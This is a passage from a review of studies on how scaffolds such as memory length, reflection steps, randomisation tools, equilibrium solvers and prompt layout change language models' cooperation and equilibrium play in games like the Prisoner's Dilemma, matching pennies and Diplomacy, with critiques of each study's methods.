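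They then fine-tuned Mistral on 1,751 samples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. Unlike the other tests, this changed the model's weights. At 80 rounds, Mistral's cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in the public goods game and from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, which was not part of the training.

Of the reasoning samples that passed the filter for forward-looking content, 98% ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model could have learned to look ahead or simply to cooperate. Two details favour the second explanation. Training also raised cooperation at short history lengths, from 37.8% to 92.1% at two rounds in the trust game, so it did not specifically correct the model's response to long histories. And in the prompts printed in the paper, the cooperative move has the same label, A0, in three of the four games.

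The A0 label can't explain everything, because in the Traveler's Dilemma it marks the least cooperative claim, and cooperation there still rose from 16.6% to 95.9% at 80 rounds. A general lesson to cooperate would explain both this result and the others. To distinguish that from an effect of reasoning about the future, researchers could train a second copy on reasoning that is equally cooperative but doesn't mention the future.

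The prompt in these experiments included both the instruction to aim for long-term rewards and a hint that the other player may react to the model's choices. Without them, the effect of history length could be larger or smaller.

### Studies in which memory mattered less

An experiment in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) is also consistent with the memory curse. Its agents move around a simulated space and interact with their neighbours. Cooperation fluctuated widely when the memory length was one, but when it was three, the population soon scattered into isolated defectors.

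Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, found that memory had almost no effect on cooperation. Copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, played 20-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, each with one of 16 personality descriptions in its prompt. They cooperated 49.0% of the time when the prompt included their past rounds with the partner and 49.3% when it didn't. Qiu infers that the personality text influenced behaviour more than reciprocity did. Personality did have a large effect, with "feeling" types cooperating in 76.4% of decisions and "thinking" types in 21.7%. Without personality text, cooperation fell to 7.4%.

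An unchanged average is limited evidence, though. It was close to the 50% that random choices would produce, and opposite changes in different personality types could have cancelled out. Qiu also found that another kind of memory affected cooperation. When the agents played several neighbours in a network, the prompt included a short summary of how many of them had cooperated in the previous round. Removing this summary, while keeping the full record of play with each partner, cut the share of pairs in which both players cooperated from 37–48%, depending on the network, to about 24%.

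*Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, tested models against a script that always defected, so the opponent never responded to their moves. After 14 of 20 rounds, the scaffold cut the visible history to the last three or the last seven rounds, deleted the opponent's defections from it, or left it unchanged as a control. In the remaining rounds, average cooperation was 4.4 to 7.0 points lower when the history was altered and 5.4 points lower in the control. The researchers interpreted the declines as showing that memory loss failed to restore cooperation, but the control shows that most of the decline was unrelated to memory loss. Models with a memory had all cooperated in the first round, before they had seen the opponent defect, which raised the average for the earlier period.

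Cutting the history to three rounds also removed very little information, because the opponent defected in every round. Having any history at all made more difference. Before the cut, the models cooperated with this constant defector 16.8% of the time with a history and 34.4% without one.

Scaffolds can also store notes that the model writes for itself. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) placed teams of three copies of the same model in a survival game where some tasks need two or three players to act together. Each copy had a private scratchpad that carried its notes from one turn to the next. On the hardest setting, removing the scratchpad lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's coordination score from 17.5% to 13.1% of the maximum, while Gemma-4-31B's fell only from 8.8% to 8.6%. The size of Gemini's drop is uncertain because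 there were ten runs, and the 95% confidence interval for its score with the scratchpad ran from 13.5% to 21.5%.

The difference is probably due to what each model wrote in its notes. Gemini wrote an ordered plan in 68.7% of its entries and Gemma in 32.5%. Gemma mostly recorded its position and status, which the next observation often repeated. Both models could still see their last eight observations and actions, so the test removed only one part of their memory. The score measures success at joint tasks, which depends on ability as well as willingness, and it can't be compared directly with a cooperation rate.

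### Which changes to memory matter

The number of rounds in the prompt poorly predicts how much a memory setting will change behaviour. A player learns much the same from three rounds of constant defection as from 14, and Monoli and colleagues found little difference between them. By contrast, a one-line summary of the neighbours' moves had a large effect on Qiu's agents because it gave them facts they could not otherwise learn. In the trust game, changing the recorded events while keeping the history at 80 rounds shifted some models' behaviour by 80 points or more.

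New information alone doesn't guarantee a change in cooperation, because models differ in whether they use it. In the trust game, the same history hardly changed Mistral's cooperation rate but took GPT-OSS-120B from near-total cooperation to near-total defection. Researchers also can't predict a model's sensitivity to memory from its size, since GPT-OSS-120B had opposite results in two games. They have to measure it for each model in each game.

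Memory length also affects results in experiments that were not designed to study it. Affonso's ten-round games displayed every past round, so the history grew from zero to nine rounds within each game, and the reported cooperation rates average over all of these lengths. GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma changed most within that range. A study that showed only the last two rounds could have reported a different rate for the same weights and payoffs, and neither rate would be better evidence of the model's true disposition.

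## Do added reasoning and reflection make the same model more or less cooperative?

A scaffold can make a model think for longer before it moves by requiring written reasoning or adding a reflection step. In Liu and colleagues' tests, long histories reduced cooperation in fewer cases when the models did not write out their reasoning, which suggests that reasoning tends to make models less cooperative. Other experiments with fixed weights have found the opposite, and the direction of the effect seems to depend on the game, the reflection prompt and the model.

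### Second thoughts in a one-round game

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had GPT-4o play a one-round public goods game in a group of four. The pool doubled, so a contributor got back half of what it gave. The prompt stated no goal and described future interaction as uncertain. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials.

The researchers then added reasoning in two ways. In the first, chain-of-thought prompting, the program required the model to list a set number of reasoning steps before choosing, and prompted it again if the list had the wrong length. Cooperation fell by about 60% with five or six steps, and was 33% with 15. In one trial, GPT-4o's steps were to clarify the objective, work out the results of contributing and of keeping the points, compare them, and finally allow for uncertainty and protect its own interest, a goal the prompt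 had not mentioned.

To test reflection, the program kept GPT-4o's first answer in the conversation and added: "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." This reduced cooperation by 57.7%, to about 41%.

The reflection result is harder to interpret because the model may have taken the request as a hint that its first answer was wrong. Choosing at random the second time would have led it to contribute in about 50% of trials, and with 100 trials, 41% is less than two standard errors below that. A useful control would have asked for a second answer without mentioning outcomes. The 33% rate with 15 steps is too low for random choice to explain, although that condition also changed the answer format from plain text to a structured list.

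GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and is now several generations old. Its 96% starting rate of cooperation also depended on the set-up. GPT-4o usually kept its point in Tewolde and colleagues' version, which offered the same return but told the model to maximise its own points.

### Reflection when reputation matters

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested reflection in a repeated donation game. In each round, the program pairs agents at random, and no two agents meet twice. One agent in each pair, the donor, can give up 1 point so that the other, the recipient, gains 5. The recipient can never reciprocate, but it posts a public message about what the donor did, which later donors can read. The researchers call this gossip system ALIGN. All the agents run on the same model, and the prompt describes them as self-interested, rational and far-sighted players in a game that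 never ends.

Public messages can make donating worthwhile. Suppose that everyone donates until a message reports a refusal, and then nobody donates again. If donating costs *c*, receiving brings *b*, and each later round counts for γ times the one before, an agent that keeps donating alternates between paying and receiving:

−*c* + γ*b* − γ²*c* + γ³*b* − … = (γ*b* − *c*)/(1 − γ²).

An agent that refuses to donate gets nothing from then on, so donating is at least as good as refusing if γ ≥ *c*/*b*. That threshold is 0.2 here, and Zhu and colleagues set γ to 0.99.

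In the reflection step, each agent reviews its own record and the public messages and considers how to maximise its long-run payoff. The program stores these reflections in the agent's memory. The researchers also ran the game without this step:

| Share of decisions to donate | With reflection | Without reflection |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 97% |
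| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | 94% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 0% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that weaker reasoners need the reflection step to avoid constant defection, while strong ones don't. This fits Kimi-K2 and Qwen3, but not every model in the table. GPT-4o Mini and Llama 4 Maverick, which the researchers class as chat models rather than reasoning models, donated almost every time without reflection. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite donated more without reflection than with it.

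Each figure averages only five runs, and with reflection the standard errors for Gemini, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 are between 16 and 24 points. For Gemini and Qwen3, a spread that large means agents donated nearly always in some runs and hardly ever in others. Universal refusal is also an equilibrium of this game, and a few early refusals could push a whole group towards it. Reflection may therefore have changed which equilibrium a group reached without greatly changing how each agent responded to others. Removing the reflection step also removed stored text from the agents' memory, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra thinking.

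### Why the effects point in opposite directions

A player that reasons carefully about its own interest should keep its points in Li and Shirado's game. In Zhu and colleagues' game, it should donate if it expects others to reward donors. The same kind of reasoning could therefore lower cooperation in the first game and raise it in the second.

Other results from the donation game support this explanation. When the researchers removed the public messages, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode never donated. With messages, DeepSeek's donation rate was 0% when γ was 0.1, 80% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.99, which fits the theoretical threshold of 0.2. GPT-4o Mini donated at least 99% of the time at all three values, so the weight placed on future payoffs apparently had little effect on its choices.

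The reflection prompts also differed. Li and Shirado asked GPT-4o to consider "the outcomes", without specifying whose outcomes or over what period. Zhu and colleagues directed each agent to its own long-run payoff and to a record of how others had behaved. The game, the prompt or the choice of models could explain why the results differed in direction. To separate these causes, researchers would need to try both reflection prompts in both games with the same model.

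Behaviour can also vary widely when the reflection step stays the same. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, ran Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments with three small models. Every five rounds, the model drafted, criticised and revised a long-term plan, and the scaffold added the latest plan to later prompts. Phi-4 cooperated in 21% of decisions when each player sought the highest personal score, and in 13% when it played only against a rival team for the highest team score. It cooperated in 43% when it played both teammates and rivals and pursued both goals. Much of this increase came from matches between teammates, which the second condition did not include.

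The study cannot show whether planning itself made the models more cooperative, because every condition included it. Cogito, another of the models, cooperated in 50 to 59% of decisions but did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so its relatively high cooperation rate may partly reflect confusion.

### Reflecting on a whole strategy

Models can also reflect on a complete strategy before the game begins. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a 1,000-round Prisoner's Dilemma, then turned the strategies into computer programs. They compared three prompts. The default prompt described the game directly. The prose prompt presented it as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, then had the model adapt its strategy to the game.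 The self-refine prompt asked the model to list the flaws in the strategy from the default prompt and rewrite it.

The researchers then simulated competition among 12 players, each assigned one of the three attitudes. In every generation, all the players met, and a copy of one player replaced another chosen at random. Players with more points had a higher chance of being copied. The simulation ended when all 12 had the same attitude. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models.

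Each simulation started with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players. The table shows the share of simulations that ended with only aggressive players, which would be about 67% if attitude made no difference to success.

| Ended all-aggressive | Default | Prose | Self-refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 35% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% | 59% |
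| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% | 28% |

Self-refinement reduced aggressive takeovers for GPT-4o and increased them by 6 to 47 points for the other five models. It also changed the models' ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest takeovers with the default prompt, but more than twice as many as GPT-5.4 Mini after self-refinement. The prose prompt had a larger effect than self-refinement on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini.

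GPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned more after self-refinement because they cooperated more. The same seems to be true of Claude Sonnet 4.6. When two of its aggressive strategies met under the default prompt, they averaged 1.00 point per round, the payoff for constant mutual defection. After refinement they averaged 2.43, not far below the 3 points for constant mutual cooperation. Willis and colleagues nevertheless warn that self-refinement could be dangerous because it makes aggressive strategies more successful.

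For Claude, an all-aggressive population therefore doesn't imply the same payoffs after refinement as before. Weighting Claude's final populations by what their members earn from each other gives roughly 2.75 points per round with the default prompt and 2.7 with self-refinement, assuming that refined neutral strategies do about as well among themselves as refined cooperative ones. If so, the rise in aggressive takeovers from 12% to 59% hardly reduced the average payoff. GPT-5.4 Mini's refined aggressive strategies, however, still averaged only 1.07 points against each other.

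These experiments provide little evidence of how a model would play without an assigned attitude. The neutral attitude comes closest, and with the default prompt, GPT-4o's neutral strategies cooperated with each other in 99% of rounds. Zúñiga Bolívar's 500 simulations per condition also overstate the sample size, because they all drew on the same 25 strategies for each attitude. Running more simulations could not show whether the model would write similar strategies if asked again.

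### Reasoning models are usually different models

Several studies compare models trained to reason at length with models that were not. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a 15-round public goods game. Players could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. Out of 20 tokens per round, GPT-4o contributed 13.7 on average and Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7, while OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2. Li and Shirado found a similar gap in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of trials and o1 in 16%.

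However, these models have different weights, and their training may differ in other ways. The gap is useful to someone choosing between them, but it does not measure how additional reasoning affects either one.

Both papers also compare different settings of the same model, and the differences there are smaller. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 and then 12.6 tokens. This is the opposite of what the paper's title suggests, although the high setting had only one run. Contributions in that run were also more extreme, with about 66% at 15 tokens or more and 30% at five or fewer, and the average payoff was lower than at the other two settings. In Li and Shirado's experiments, turning on extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered cooperation from 100% to 96% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and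 from 99% to 93% in the public goods game. Affonso found that Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated about as much with thinking as without it.

Even the same two models can rank differently in different studies. In Li and Shirado's one-round public goods game, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 contributed in 0% of trials, while its V3 model contributed in 23%. R1 was more cooperative than V3 in Affonso's games, most of which lasted ten rounds. Repetition could explain the reversal, but the prompts and opponents also differed.

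### Rates near 0% or 100%

A model that always or never cooperates can look insensitive to its scaffold because its cooperation rate has little room to change (a ceiling or floor effect). A common statistical model treats the cooperation rate as an S-shaped function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* is the underlying tendency to cooperate. Lowering *x* by 1 cuts a rate of 50% to 27%, but a rate of 99% only to 97%. A study with 100 trials would easily detect the first change but probably miss the second.

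In Li and Shirado's results, DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in 3% of Prisoner's Dilemma trials and R1 in none. The two models differed much more in the dictator game, where a player decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner. V3 gave away 48.8 on average and R1 only 27.6. Extended thinking likewise lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation by only four percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it cut the average gift in the dictator game from 41.0 points to 32.1.

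The same problem affects studies of memory. Without written reasoning, Gemma-3-12B cooperated at least 99.9% of the time at every history length in one of Liu and colleagues' games. Memory may still have had an effect too small to move the rate away from 100%.

A model's starting rate of cooperation also limits which way reflection can change it. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of Li and Shirado's trials, so reflection could hardly have increased its cooperation. Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 never donated without reflection, so reflection could not have made them less cooperative. These different starting rates may explain part of the apparent conflict between the two studies. In a one-round game like that of Tewolde and colleagues, where recent models already defected almost every time, reflection could hardly reduce cooperation further.

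Researchers can avoid this by choosing payoffs that produce intermediate rates before they change the scaffold. In the donation game, DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode donated 80% of the time when γ was 0.5. Removing the reflection step there would test its importance better than removing it at 0.99, where the model donated every time with or without it.

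## Do tools and game interfaces change whether a model plays the equilibrium?

A reflection step gives the model more of its own text to read. A scaffold can also hand part of the work to other software, such as a random-number generator, a search program or an equilibrium solver. If the system then plays closer to equilibrium, it can be hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the model.

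### Randomising in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ.

| | Second player: heads | Second player: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **First player: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would always do better by switching. The players need mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each option. If the second player chooses heads with probability *q*, the first player averages 2*q* − 1 from heads and 1 − 2*q* from tails. These averages are equal only when *q* is 1/2. At any other value, the first player has a single best choice, which the second player could exploit. The same argument applies to the first player's probabilities, so both players randomise evenly in equilibrium.

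*Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (Silva, 2024) tested the open-weight model Mistral v0.3. When asked, the model correctly stated that the equilibrium was 50-50. But over 1,000 trials it chose heads 77.9% of the time, and 81.6% when the prompt told it to play the equilibrium. When the prompt instead asked it to choose "in valid Python code", it wrote a program that picks heads or tails with equal probability, so running the program produces equilibrium play from the same weights.

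Silva then raised the opponent's payoff for matching on heads from 1 to 7. In equilibrium, the model should now choose heads with probability *q* = 1/5, which makes the opponent's average payoff from heads, 7*q* − (1 − *q*), equal to its average payoff from tails, 1 − 2*q*. The model wrote the same 50-50 program, which suggests that it repeated a familiar answer instead of working out the new one. The even split still guaranteed the model its equilibrium average of zero, but it let the opponent average 3 points by always playing heads, compared with 0.6 in equilibrium.

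Experiments like this raise three separate questions: whether the system plays the equilibrium, whether the model can use the right tool, and whether the model is inclined to play the equilibrium without that tool. Silva's system played the equilibrium of the standard game when its code was running. The model could write the necessary program when the prompt asked for code, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would have done so if the prompt had only allowed code. Without code, the model's choices were far from even.

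Newer models also struggle to randomise. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability. When that probability was 49%, the models answered "0" almost every time. In a practical problem that called for a random choice, five models calculated the correct probabilities but didn't follow them.

### When models can choose whether to randomise

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six recent models an optional tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. In one task, the prompt told the model what probability to give each option. Without the tool, the models nearly always chose the option with the higher probability. With it, they requested a number in more than 99% of decisions, and their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less, about what sampling noise alone would produce. All six could therefore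 use the tool correctly.

The other task was a version of matching pennies in which one player, Row, gets a larger prize for one of the two possible matches. Row should still randomise evenly, because Row's probabilities have to leave the other player, Column, indifferent between its two options, and Column's prizes haven't changed. Column should put probability 1/*k* on the option that could give Row the large prize, where *k* is the ratio of that prize to the base prize. Foster set *k* to 2, 4 and 8. The prompt stated no probabilities and said the tool was available if the model found it useful.

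| | Used the tool (*k* = 4 or 8) | Average error without tool | Average error with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 17.3 points | 2.2 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 19.5 | 4.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 25.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% | 22.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 17.1 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 18.5 | 19.1 |

The error is the gap between a model's choice frequencies and the equilibrium, averaged over both roles and all three values of *k*. Adding the same tool brought Haiku close to equilibrium but left Gemma about as far from it as before, so the scaffold's effect again depended on the model.

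Gemma's result can't be due to an inability to use the tool, because the model requested a number in 98% of decisions when *k* was 2. It seldom did so when the prize was larger. Foster also read 16 of Gemma's replies from games without the tool. In all 16, Gemma calculated the equilibrium correctly and then gave a reason for picking one option. Nemotron used the tool in most decisions but randomised with the wrong probabilities. As Column, it chose the option in question about 31% of the time when *k* was 8, instead of 12.5%.

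Declining to randomise isn't necessarily a mistake. In equilibrium both options have the same average payoff, so a player loses nothing by picking one unless the opponent can predict the choice. Foster's prompt described a single game against an unknown participant, but prediction becomes a realistic threat when many copies of one model play against the same opponents. Foster estimated that an opponent that had learned the models' habits could earn about 4 to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against Qwen, Gemini, Gemma or Nemotron, even with the tool available. Foster found no clear gain against Haiku or Luna.

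A model can also be predictable even when its average frequencies match the equilibrium. When *k* was 2 and there was no tool, all six models, playing as Row, nearly always chose whichever option the prompt listed first. Because Foster had varied the order, their choices averaged out to about 50%, the equilibrium frequency.

Playing without a tool also covers more than one condition, because a prompt can give the model a way to randomise. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes a prompt that has the model write a random string and derive its answer from it. With this prompt, a model was able to defend itself at rock-paper-scissors against strong programs that tried to exploit patterns in its play.

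### Attaching an equilibrium solver

Some scaffolds take the strategic decision away from the model. Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, did this for conversations in which players scheduled meetings, traded fruit or debated. At each turn, a player could follow one of a few instructions, such as using a calm, assertive or submissive tone in the fruit trade. PaLM 2, a Google model, wrote messages under the different instructions, which produced a tree of possible conversations. A language model then scored each conversation's outcome for both players.

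The solver used counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), an algorithm that goes through the game tree repeatedly. At each decision, it calculates how much better the player would have done with each alternative, then makes the better ones more likely. The scaffold added the solver's chosen instruction to the prompt, and PaLM 2 wrote the message.

Gemp and colleagues measured distance from equilibrium with NashConv, the total that players could gain by each switching alone to their best alternative:

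NashConv(*s*) = Σᵢ [max *u*ᵢ(*s*′ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*s*)],

where the maximum is over player *i*'s alternatives *s*′ᵢ. It is zero in a Nash equilibrium. They also measured how much a player gained by switching to the solver's advice when both players had previously had none. The averages cover 200 generated games:

| | Gain from following the solver | NashConv when both follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.106 | 0.024 |
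| Scheduling meetings | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Trading fruit | 0.038 | 0.009 |

Debates were scored 0 or 1, so the gain there was about a tenth of the possible range. In all three settings, players gained more by adopting the solver's advice than they could gain by abandoning it once both followed it.

These figures describe the whole system, in which PaLM 2's role was to carry out instructions. It did so imperfectly, since another model could identify the requested style of argument in 75 of 100 debate messages. The low NashConv also applies only to the listed instructions and to payoffs that a language model estimated. When the researchers let a program search for new tones in the fruit trade, it selected "angry" as the best response it could find to the original mix. A player free to write anything might have found an even better response.

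In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to call a solver. Over 100 games of Leduc Hold'em, a simplified form of poker, Qwen2.5-7B lost 68.5 chips to a program that plays close to equilibrium. After training, with the solver available, it lost only 3. The researchers attribute the remaining loss to occasional errors in calling the solver, but a loss this small could also be luck.

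This training changed the weights, so the improvement is not purely a scaffold effect. A version trained on expert play without access to the solver still lost 34 chips, which suggests the solver accounted for much of the gain. The training taught the model to get the equilibrium move from the solver and use it. The improvement doesn't show how the model would bet if the solver were unavailable.

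### Code that keeps track of the rules

In *GAMEBENCH*, Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested two older OpenAI models on nine lesser-known board, card and social games. According to their ratings, step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4's chance of beating a player that moves at random from 40% to 66%, and GPT-3.5's from about 50% to 64%. GPT-4 gained more partly because it started lower, having lost every match in one of the games. A more elaborate scaffold, in which GPT-4 also predicted future positions, raised its chance only to 60%. The researchers suggest that errors in its predictions may have accumulated.

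Later scaffolds use code to make those predictions. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* by Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), a language model turns the rules and some sample games into a program, which a search algorithm uses to choose moves. In nine of ten games, this system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. Its play still depends on the program being right, and *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) shows that a program can pass accuracy tests based on random games and still be inadequate for serious play.

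A legality check can change how models rank. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoHarness* that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition. They had Flash write code that rejects illegal moves and prompts the model for another. In 16 one-player games, Flash's average score rose from 0.673 to 0.745, overtaking the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.707. In two-player games, Flash with its checker won 56.3% of matches against Pro and lost 38.2%. These results show that a poor result in a game can reflect trouble with the rules, but they don't show which model is the better strategist, because Pro had no checker.

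Lou and colleagues also had Flash write a complete playing program for each one-player game. These programs averaged 0.870, slightly more than GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort (0.844). As with the strategies that models wrote in advance for the Prisoner's Dilemma, no language model was involved during play, so the programs are evidence of what Flash can write but not of how it would act if it chose each move itself.

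### Bolder play or a clearer prompt in Diplomacy?

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate and then give simultaneous orders to their armies and fleets. A unit can move, support another unit or hold its position. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced a scaffold that lets ordinary language models play the full game. The researchers thought the models ordered units to hold too often, so they rewrote the prompt three times.

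| Prompt | Main change | Mistral-Small's hold orders |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 58.9% |
| Version 1 | Ranked the actions, with support for the player's own attacks first | 45.8% |
| Version 2 | Described nearly every hold as a wasted turn | 40.8% |
| Version 3 | Demanded attacks and added examples of support orders | 24.1% |

Another small model, Devstral-Small, won three of ten games with the original prompt and nine of ten with version 3. If the prompts were equally good, a difference this large would occur about 2% of the time.

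The simplest explanation for the fall in hold orders is that Mistral-Small followed its instructions. Version 3 included the claim that holding had a "0% WIN RATE", and even a cautious player would attack if they believed that. The result is poor evidence that the model had become bolder, or that it had been timid before. It may have held earlier because it lacked the information that holding is usually a weak move.

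The prompts also seem to have made the game easier to play. The success rate of move orders rose with each version, and encouragement to attack doesn't obviously explain that rise. In separate tests, Devstral-Small gave more successful orders when the prompt included either a short list of possible moves or an explanation of support orders with 12 examples. Neither addition urged the model to attack, but these tests didn't measure how often it held.

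Some holds may not have been the model's choice, because the scaffold substituted a hold if a model repeatedly failed to give a valid order. Clearer instructions could therefore reduce holds without any change in strategy. This is unlikely to explain the whole fall of 35 percentage points, since the game rejected only 6 to 14% of orders in the study's main benchmark. Researchers could distinguish the explanations by adding the examples and the encouragement in separate tests, and counting only the holds that the model itself chose.

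Holding less often would not by itself mean that the model was playing closer to equilibrium. No one has computed an equilibrium for full Diplomacy because the game is too complex, so there is no equilibrium rate of holding to compare with. The win rate shows that the new prompt worked better against those opponents, but other players might have punished the same aggression.

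## How large is the scaffold's effect beside that of wording, task and model?

The Diplomacy study shows that a better prompt can change a system's results, but it doesn't show whether that change is large compared with the difference between two models or two games. To find out, researchers have to vary the scaffold and also the model, the game or both, and few studies do. It also helps to separate a scaffold's structure, such as extra calls, memory and tools, from its text, because changing the text alone can have very large effects.

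### One persona in three layouts

The largest of these text effects appears in two 2026 papers by Ye, Cao and colleagues, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* and a fuller study, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. Four models played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as in Affonso's study. The prompt gave each model a persona, a short description of a character who maximises its long-term payoff, studies the opponent for exploitable patterns and adjusts its strategy to gain an advantage. The researchers wrote the persona as prose, as a bulleted list and as a two-column table, and ran each version 30 times.

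In self-play, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of decisions when its persona was written as prose and in 23.0% when it was written as bullets. This is a drop of 75 percentage points (95% confidence interval 62 to 88), and the earlier paper reported a drop of 76. Changing the layout of a few lines therefore shifted one model's cooperation rate by about as much as the 70-point gap between the most and least cooperative of Affonso's 25 models.

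The prose and the bullets differ in wording. The last bullet separately instructs the model to stay strategic and competitive, while the prose mentions staying competitive only in passing. But the table repeats the bullets almost exactly, and GPT-5.2 cooperated 97.0% of the time with the table, so the wording alone can't explain the fall in cooperation. Unreadable replies are also an unlikely cause, although the program counted a reply as a defection if it was still unreadable after one retry.

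Ye and colleagues also tested each model against four scripted players: tit-for-tat, a random player, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. The table below gives the size of each change in percentage points, ignoring its direction. The figures for scripted players are averages over all four.

| | Prose or bullets, self-play | Prose or bullets, scripted | Prose or table, self-play | Prose or table, scripted |
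|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 27.1 | 1.2 | 58.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 31.5 | 14.3 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.7 | 7.0 | 36.0 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.3 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 |

In self-play, replacing prose with bullets affected GPT-5.2 more than 50 times as much as DeepSeek, but against scripted players it affected GPT-5.2 less than three times as much. DeepSeek's copies were probably cooperating almost all the time. When their cooperation fell by 1.3 percentage points, their average payoff fell by only 0.013 points per round, which fits occasional defections from mutual cooperation. If they had mostly been defecting, the payoff would have fallen about three times as much. But GPT-5.2 also started near 100%, so DeepSeek's high starting rate doesn't explain why only GPT-5.2's cooperation collapsed.

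GPT-5.2 cooperated with its own copy almost every time, yet in Ye and colleagues' earlier paper it earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with prose against the player that always cooperates. Defecting against that player earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so GPT-5.2 always defected with the table and always cooperated with prose. It cooperated with prose even though the other player would never retaliate and its persona included an instruction to look for exploitable patterns. Depending on which layout it used, a study could have called the model exploitative or too generous.

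But a copy that nearly always cooperates produces almost the same history of moves as a player that always cooperates. If GPT-5.2 had received the same prompts in both cases, it should have made nearly the same moves. Something besides the other player's behaviour must have differed between the two kinds of game. It may have been a label, since the history called the other player "Opponent" in scripted games and "Other agent" in self-play. Ye and colleagues may be right to conclude that interaction between models can amplify or weaken the effect of a persona's layout, but their comparison seems to have changed more than the opponent.

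### Rewording the game and reformatting the history

Other changes to the text had smaller effects. Ye and colleagues kept the prose persona and described the two moves in neutral terms, in moral terms ("cooperate fairly" or "exploit") or in terms of risk. The moral wording raised GPT-5.2's cooperation in self-play by 19.3 points over the neutral wording. For every other model, cooperation differed by at most 9 points between any two wordings.

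They also presented the same past rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. In 22 of 24 comparisons, cooperation changed by less than 10 points. The two exceptions, both for Gemini, were not statistically significant. This test covers only how the scaffold displays the history, not the history's length, which had much larger effects in some of Liu and colleagues' games.

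The figures also suggest that an unexamined setting can matter about as much as the moral wording. That wording raised GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 19.3 points, so the rate with the neutral wording was at most 80.7%. In the persona experiment, the model cooperated 98.2% of the time with the same prose persona. Some other difference between the two experiments, planned or not, therefore changed the rate by at least 17 points.

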